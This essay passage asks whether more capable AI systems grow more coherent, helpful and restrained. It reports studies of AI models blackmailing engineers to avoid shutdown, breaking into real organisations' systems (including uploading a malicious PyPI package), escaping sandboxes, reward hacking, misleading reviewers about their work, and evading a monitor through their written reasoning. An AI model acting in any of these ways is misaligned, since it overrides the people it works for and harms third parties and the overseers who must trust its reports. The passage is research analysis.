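If a trading program's reward is the money it has left, and it often completes the whole circle of trades in training, reinforcement learning will probably correct it. But training can also teach circular preferences. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol rate the program's choices between two sites at a time, and the program gets a reward whenever it agrees with the majority. It will learn the majority's preferences for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Nothing in its training will penalize this circle, because the program never loses money by trading around it.

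Developers might even deliberately reward AI systems for violating the axioms. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes training AI systems to obey absolute prohibitions, such as never taking more than a small risk of killing someone, whatever the benefits. His example is a painkiller that cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system gets a reward when the patient recovers and a severe penalty when the patient dies. Under Barrington's proposal, it gets a penalty for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers.

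A system that followed such rules would violate the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. Under this principle, if someone ought to do the same thing whether or not some fact is true, they ought to do it even without knowing whether it is true. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who is aiming a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber and knows that exactly one is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will do nothing. Ronnie must never do something that is certain to kill someone, but he may take a 1% risk of killing someone for a large enough benefit.

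If Ronnie knew the first chamber was loaded, he shouldn't pull the trigger, because that would certainly kill Amber. If he knew it was empty, he still shouldn't pull it, because he would frighten her for nothing. But since he doesn't know, he should pull it. Barrington argues that training wouldn't push a system out of this pattern of choices, because the system would lose reward by abandoning it. Arguments for the opposite view assume that reward depends only on the value of outcomes, but developers can set it up differently.

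Rewarding the right choices in training also doesn't determine what a system will choose in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works on its patients. One treatment succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, so the AI prescribes the first. It then has to treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

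Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease. Both fit everything the AI did and observed in training. According to one, the first treatment will succeed with 80% of the new patients and the second with 20%. According to the other, the first will succeed with 40% and the second with 80%. An AI with either set of beliefs would be perfectly coherent, and nobody could tell from its behaviour in training which treatment it would choose for the new patients.

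Training also wouldn't penalise a system that used one set of beliefs when a doctor asked the question and the other when a patient asked, because both sets lead to the same choices throughout training. The inconsistency wouldn't hurt the system's performance until the new patients arrived.

### Are larger models' preferences more coherent?

How coherent AI systems have become is an empirical question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers.

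They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. Their method treats the value of each outcome as varying from one answer to the next around an average *μ*, with variance *σ*². The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If *x* is ahead by 1 and the variances add up to 1, it picks *x* about 84% of the time.

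Larger models had more definite preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices better. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from choosing by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

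This is good evidence that larger models give more consistent answers about what they prefer, but weaker evidence that they satisfy the axioms. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't reveal a preferential gap, because it must pick one even if it can't compare them. To find gaps, the researchers would have needed to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then preferred it, as in the example of the egg and the extra dollar. Combining answers from both orders can also make a flaw look like indifference, since a model that always picks the first option will choose each option 50% of the time.

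The tests also mostly measure models' stated preferences, while a money pump exploits an agent's choices. A model might rank 500 outcomes consistently and still make contradictory choices during a long task.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that they actively resist such changes. But larger models also tended to be more averse to gaining power through physical force. So as the models became more coherent, their preferences changed, but not always in ways that Smith's ideal agent would approve of.

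### Do capable models fail more systematically?

A system's mistakes are another place to look for coherence. If a system is steadily pursuing the wrong goal, its mistakes should resemble each other. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time is right on average, so its squared error, which is also 9, comes entirely from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1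 for the second.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When asked about being disconnected, for instance, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

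Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this result. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions but less systematic on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

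Hägele and colleagues conclude that AI failures may come to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, Omohundro overestimates how quickly AI systems become coherent as they grow more capable.

Several critics think the "Hot Mess" paper's conclusion goes too far. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, objects that the technical measure isn't what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are inconclusive. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three problems with different causes and remedies. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, had proposed the underlying theory in 2023 in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, and a reader pointed out that he counted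 a thermostat as extremely coherent.

A commenter on RobertM's post asks how agents could be getting less coherent while AI companies are competing to have them stay on task for longer and longer. This is possible partly because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is due to variance, not the amount. Suppose a model's total error falls from 50 to 5 while the share due to variance rises from 40% to 80%. Its error-incoherence has doubled, but the error due to variance has fallen from 20 to 4. The model has become much more consistent, though its remaining error is mostly random.

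The study also used tasks with clear right answers, where the researchers saw no significant mismatch between what developers wanted and what they rewarded. The researchers worry that such a mismatch, where it exists, will cause most of the error in very capable systems, because other sources of error shrink as systems improve. In that case, a system could become more and more reliable at doing the wrong thing. Averaging several attempts also reduces variance, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with groups of up to 32 answers, but a system can't average its actions if the first one is irreversible.

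The two studies are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked to compare them and still make scattered mistakes when it tries to bring one about. But both studies tested models that are now old, and agents have since taken on much longer projects. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. They got the goal from another AI agent, not a human. Evidently, agents can make many random errors and still pursue a harmful goal together.

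Researchers have no agreed way to measure how far a system has goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposed a measure based on how well a system's behaviour fits the pursuit of some reward, but it was tested only in simple environments and on a small language model. Two years later, Levine still presents defining an AI's goals and beliefs as a problem for mathematicians.

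### A perfectly coherent paperclip maximiser

Even if training eventually removed every inconsistency, the resulting system could still want only paperclips. If it always prefers more paperclips to fewer, and judges a gamble by the average number of paperclips it would yield, it satisfies all four axioms.

The axioms constrain the form of an agent's preferences, not their content. If a preference ranking is complete and transitive, so is its reverse, and the other two axioms still hold. So for every coherent agent that wants all agents to have agential capacities, there could be an equally coherent agent that wants none of them to, and no argument from the axioms alone could favour the first over the second.

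Removing a circular preference also doesn't settle what an agent will want most. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can escape the money pump by reversing any one of these preferences, and its favourite will be A, B or C depending on which one it reverses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general, broadly Humean point that expected utility theory constrains instrumental preferences but not intrinsic ones.

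Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences are more coherent and also more similar to each other. They suspect that the similarity arises because developers train the models on much of the same text. If so, it doesn't show that coherence leads to particular values. They also retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations the retraining didn't cover. So the content of models' preferences seems to come from what people train them on, and people can change it.

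Smith would agree that coherence in this sense isn't enough. The mother who wants to believe in her son's innocence whatever the evidence could satisfy all four axioms, and nobody could then pump money out of her by offering trades. Smith would still say she falls short of the ideal.

Smith adds robustness, starting from an idea similar to Omohundro's, that an ideal agent or a self-improving system guards against dangers that may never arise. But Omohundro's chess robot does this by copying itself and seizing resources, and Smith has to show that this kind of security is too fragile for an ideal agent. Without that argument, a system could become as coherent as the axioms require, and as safe from exploitation as Omohundro imagines, and still want only paperclips.

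## Do more capable AI systems help more and interfere less?

The AI systems people use today will explain a tax form, comfort someone after a bad day and refuse to help with a burglary, and newer systems usually do these things better than older ones. Nobody has built a paperclip maximiser. These facts could be taken as evidence that AI systems are getting closer to what Smith's ideal agent wants as they become more capable.

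If more capable AI systems do help more and interfere less, that would support a bridge premise, the claim that the more capable a system is, the closer its desires come to the ideal agent's. If this premise is true, the desires to help and not to interfere should get stronger as systems become more capable, even when nobody trains them to have these desires. Experiments on real systems can test this prediction but not Smith's derivation, because no real system is an ideal agent, so a chatbot that lies doesn't refute him.

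Most of the evidence concerns interference, such as lying, sabotage and breaking into computers. Helping, in Smith's narrow sense of making sure that agents can know the world and realise their desires, is harder to measure. A chatbot that writes a student's essay is helpful in the everyday sense but may leave the student less able to think. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) worry that when assistants take over people's daily tasks, people might lose their skills and then start to doubt whether they can question the assistants' advice.

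### Companies train their models to behave well

The friendliness of released models is weak evidence for the bridge premise because companies train them to be friendly. Companies improve this training with each generation while also making the models more capable, so better behaviour could come from either change.

A test that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has used since 2025 shows how misleading the trend can be. The test puts a model in a fictional dilemma where, for example, it can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and that no Claude model has done so since Haiku 4.5. From these results alone, a reader might conclude that smarter models are kinder.

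But Anthropic had changed its safety training in between. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer report on the same research, that the safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered situations where a model uses tools and acts by itself. Anthropic later filled this gap and trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas very similar to those in the test.

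Training can also hide a link between capability and restraint. If a company accidentally rewards a model for cheating on programming tasks, the model may behave worse as it becomes more capable, even if greater capability alone would have improved its behaviour.

### Does learning about the world teach a system to care?

There are serious reasons to expect more capable AI systems to have some concern for others. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, explains why there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically.

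Railton's main model is the human infant. He argues that children can learn much of a language by forming expectations and correcting them, though psychologists used to think they had to be born with a grammar. Infants learn in the same way about people, the most important part of their surroundings. By nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do, and later they understand that other people can want different things or believe something false. By three or four, they will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

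Railton also cites research showing that psychopaths have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves, contrary to their portrayal in popular culture as brilliant and controlled. He accepts that some manipulative people are intelligent and do well by taking advantage of others, but he distinguishes exploiting a community that shares knowledge from building one. He compares self-driving cars that share what they learn about driving safely with cars that each use their data to get ahead of the others.

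Dung notes that Railton doesn't claim every possible superintelligence would be moral. Railton's hypothesis is therefore strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, though it would make an immoral superintelligence unlikely. Dung's main reply is that a system can understand morality without being motivated to act morally. He thinks someone would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities in order to undermine the thesis.

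Railton could answer that sensitivity to ethical concerns, as he defines it, includes responding to them appropriately as well as noticing them. But much of his evidence from infancy is about noticing. A girl who knows what her brother wants, and what he falsely believes, can more easily comfort him, but she can also more easily trick him into giving up his dessert. Railton thinks an artificial system could have something like empathy if it modelled other people's states of mind and also gave their goals weight for their own sake. A swindler models his victims' states of mind without giving their goals that weight.

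The research on psychopaths is more relevant to Dung's reply, because psychopaths lack concern as well as understanding. But it shows that certain problems tend to occur together in humans, and these problems might have a common cause in the human brain that an AI system wouldn't share.

In a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton describe human moral capacities as part of people's general problem-solving skills. They also argue that AI agents will have an interest in mutual restraint, because they will need security and resources whatever their goals are, and a superintelligence that dominated everyone would threaten other AI agents as much as humans. This reason is instrumental, so it does little to restrain an agent that has a good chance of becoming dominant itself.

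Chai and Railton don't expect all this to happen automatically. Evolution favoured humans inclined to get on with each other, but developers train AI agents from scratch, and an agent's motivation to follow norms depends on its reward function. They conclude that AI agents need an "upbringing" as careful as a child's. This fits better with the view that capable systems can learn to care about others than with the view that they will do so without anyone trying to teach them.

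### Values learned from text

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes another way intelligence and values could develop together. Language models learn to continue text that people have written, and in doing so they learn what people value as well as what they know. For example, a model finishing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably produce words like "morally wrong", because that is how people would finish it.

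The paper adds that values make intelligence possible by narrowing what a system has to consider. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers, and no computer could compare them all. A language model considers only plausible continuations, and which continuations it treats as plausible reflects human values. The paper argues that a language model asked to design the most efficient paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

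Something has to narrow the search, but it needn't be concern for others. A burglar planning a break-in also ignores nearly everything he could do, and he uses his knowledge of locks and alarms to decide what to consider. If models get their values from text, those values should also depend on what the text contains, and human writing contains plenty of bad examples.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that such examples caused much of the blackmail. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and, having been trained on a lot of science fiction, behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Training a model on new stories about AIs that behave well made it significantly less likely to misbehave, although the stories weren't written with blackmail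 in mind. This supports the claim that models absorb values from text, but it doesn't show that those values improve as models become more capable.

### Knowing better without behaving better

If moral understanding reliably brought moral motivation, models that know more about ethics should also behave better. Richard Ren and colleagues studied a related question in *Safetywashing* (2024) by comparing language models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. More capable models did better on tests of moral knowledge, but not on every test of how they behave. The models in that study are now old. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites more recent work suggesting that models' moral reasoning has improved along with their general reasoning.

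AI systems' behaviour doesn't always match what they say. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling price-fixing unethical. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose reports convinced reviewers that the systems had accomplished things they hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. Misleading people about one's work is interference in Smith's sense, and a system that writes well can do it more effectively.

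### Claude models that broke into real systems

Anthropic's assessment is mainly about a series of accidents during its cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to break into a machine and find a secret piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth.

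In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. In the reruns, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but continued attacking until the evidence was unmistakable.

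Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran this incident too and asked the model whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that nobody had. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which the model accessed or attacked the company's system from about 69% to 23%. So Opus 4.7 responded to a lack of permission when someone pointed it out, but it raised the question by itself in only 1.5% of reruns.

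A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real. When Anthropic reran the incident from the same point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Its original decision to stop resembles the restraint that the bridge premise predicts, but Smith would not count it as robust, because it was largely luck.

Four incidents are too few to show a trend, so Anthropic simulated similar situations and tested eight models in them. In one simulation, a model could find the secret information only by exceeding the limits of its task. Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. In another simulation, the model couldn't finish a programming task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain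 it.

| Model | Did something severely harmful | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of these models. It never tried to leave the sandbox, as the bridge premise would lead us to expect, but it did something severely harmful more often than five of the other seven models. Mythos 5, its immediate predecessor, was by far the worst on that measure. A sudden jump in capability probably doesn't explain the difference between the two.

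These figures don't show how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to get them to misbehave. The models that caused severe harm also believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Shooting people in a video game doesn't show a desire to kill. But Mythos 5 wrongly concluded the same about the real internet, so a model that behaves well only when it thinks a situation is real may still do a lot of damage.

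### Fooling oneself

Anthropic found that the models in these incidents often interpreted the evidence in a biased way so that they could carry on with their task. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions without the rest of the incident, the copies were much more likely to see that the systems were real.

This matters for the bridge premise because Smith's ideal agent also wants not to interfere with its own attempts to know the world. Mythos 5 seems to have fallen short of this ideal, much like the mother who wants to believe in her son's innocence. Unlike her, though, it may have wanted only to finish its task. Even an agent with purely instrumental reasons usually has one for keeping its beliefs accurate, so we might have expected a very capable model to do better.

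Newer models do better overall. Anthropic scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Its older models mostly averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained those last two models, so the improvement was a side effect.

This result favours the bridge premise more than any other in the assessment. But the side effect may not have come from capability. Anthropic thinks it came from changes to the models' training tasks, including tasks meant to teach appropriate behaviour. The trend is also uneven, since a model called Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, better than Mythos 5.

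### Changing a model's conduct without changing its ability

A better way to separate capability from training is to train copies of the same model differently. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, training one version with a few tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible and one version without them. On these tasks, the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic released the version trained without them because employees found it much more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake.

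In a later comparison, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from halfway through its reinforcement learning and trained it on more of these tasks. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 in the halfway model to about 2.8 in the copy with the extra tasks, and to about 4.1 in the released Mythos 5. So two models with the same origin can differ considerably because of their training. The released model's smaller improvement might reflect growing capability or the rest of its training.

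Kutasov and colleagues also varied the training of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of their dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this training data.

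Another kind of training worked just as well with much less material. In the training examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave good advice, yet Sonnet 4 itself learned to behave better. It also did better in a broader set of tests, whereas training on near-copies of the dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour in separate audits.

This gives Railton's hypothesis some support. In language models, at least, learning to reason about ethics can change what a model does in a very different situation. Dung could reply that the examples taught the model to favour certain actions as well as to understand them. Either way, the improvement came from teaching Sonnet 4 about ethics, not from making it more capable.

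OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. OpenAI trained a model on documents about misaligned AIs before training it in reasoning. The documents made the model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic tests, whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AIs made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and stories lasted through later training, so the outcome may depend on the model and the material.

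Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of AI models at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If capable models already had a strong tendency towards the two desires, we might expect a little training to have broader effects than this. But if training generalises poorly, it is a less likely explanation for good behaviour in situations far from anything it covered, so such behaviour would be stronger evidence of such a tendency.

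### When training makes a model worse

Bad behaviour can generalise too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

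The researchers also trained a copy on the same flawed code, but with requests in which users asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a security class. That copy did not become malicious. The difference apparently came from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it, rather than the code itself.

This suggests that a model's skills and values are connected, as Railton thinks, since training in one narrow skill changed the model's attitude to humanity. But the change was for the worse, though it might as easily have been for the better. The effect was also much weaker in GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. One comparison is weak evidence, but if greater capability protected a model's good intentions, we would expect the larger model to have changed less.

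Anthropic found something similar in a newer and more capable model. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 in conditions that encouraged "reward hacking", or exploiting a flaw in a task to get a reward instead of doing the task properly. It then tested this version in a simulation based on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic made the break-ins easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. The altered model attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary Claude models never did.

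The zeros show that very capable models can leave others alone even when interfering would be easy. But Anthropic had trained those models to behave well, and Opus 4.8's capability did not prevent different training from producing a model that often attacked.

### How to separate capability from training

None of these studies measures what happens when a model becomes more capable without any training in how to treat others. An experiment could do this in four steps:

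1. Train models of several sizes on the same text.
2. Train each of them further in skills such as programming and planning, without rewarding them for honesty or kindness, and check that the tasks don't reward cheating.
3. Make a copy of each model and give the copies alignment training as well.
4. Test all the models in situations that their training didn't cover.

The models without alignment training are essential. Suppose the tests measure how often a model interferes with others, and compare these invented results:

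| | If capability brings restraint | If only alignment training does |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, no alignment training | 40% | 40% |
| Large model, no alignment training | 10% | 40% |
| Small model, with alignment training | 15% | 15% |
| Large model, with alignment training | 5% | 5% |

In both columns, the large model with alignment training interferes less than the small one. In the second column, this is only because the large model learns more from the same alignment training. Someone who looked only at models like those companies release would see interference fall from 15% to 5% and could not tell which explanation was right.

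The tests would need opportunities to interfere that even the smallest model could take, as in Anthropic's Hugging Face simulation. Otherwise a small model might seem restrained only because it didn't know how to break in. Some tests should also measure helping. For example, a model could have a chance to teach another agent to check its own sources, when no one has asked the model to and doing so would slightly set back the model's own task.

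Researchers should judge the models by their actions, not just their explanations. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Written reasoning may also reveal less in more capable models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

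The text in the first step is a harder problem, because if it contains ordinary human writing, a larger model may behave better only because it has learned more about what people approve of. Researchers could repeat the experiment with different collections of text, for example one in which characters usually keep their promises and one in which they usually break them when doing so benefits them. If models just get their values from the text, the two groups of models should continue to behave differently as they become more capable, or differ even more. If capability itself leads to the ideal agent's desires, both groups should come to interfere less.

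Some tests should also involve agents that can't retaliate, can't reward the model and will never find out what it did. A model that becomes more restrained only towards agents that could harm it may just be getting better at looking after its own goals. If the bridge premise is true, more capable models will also be more restrained towards agents that can't harm them.
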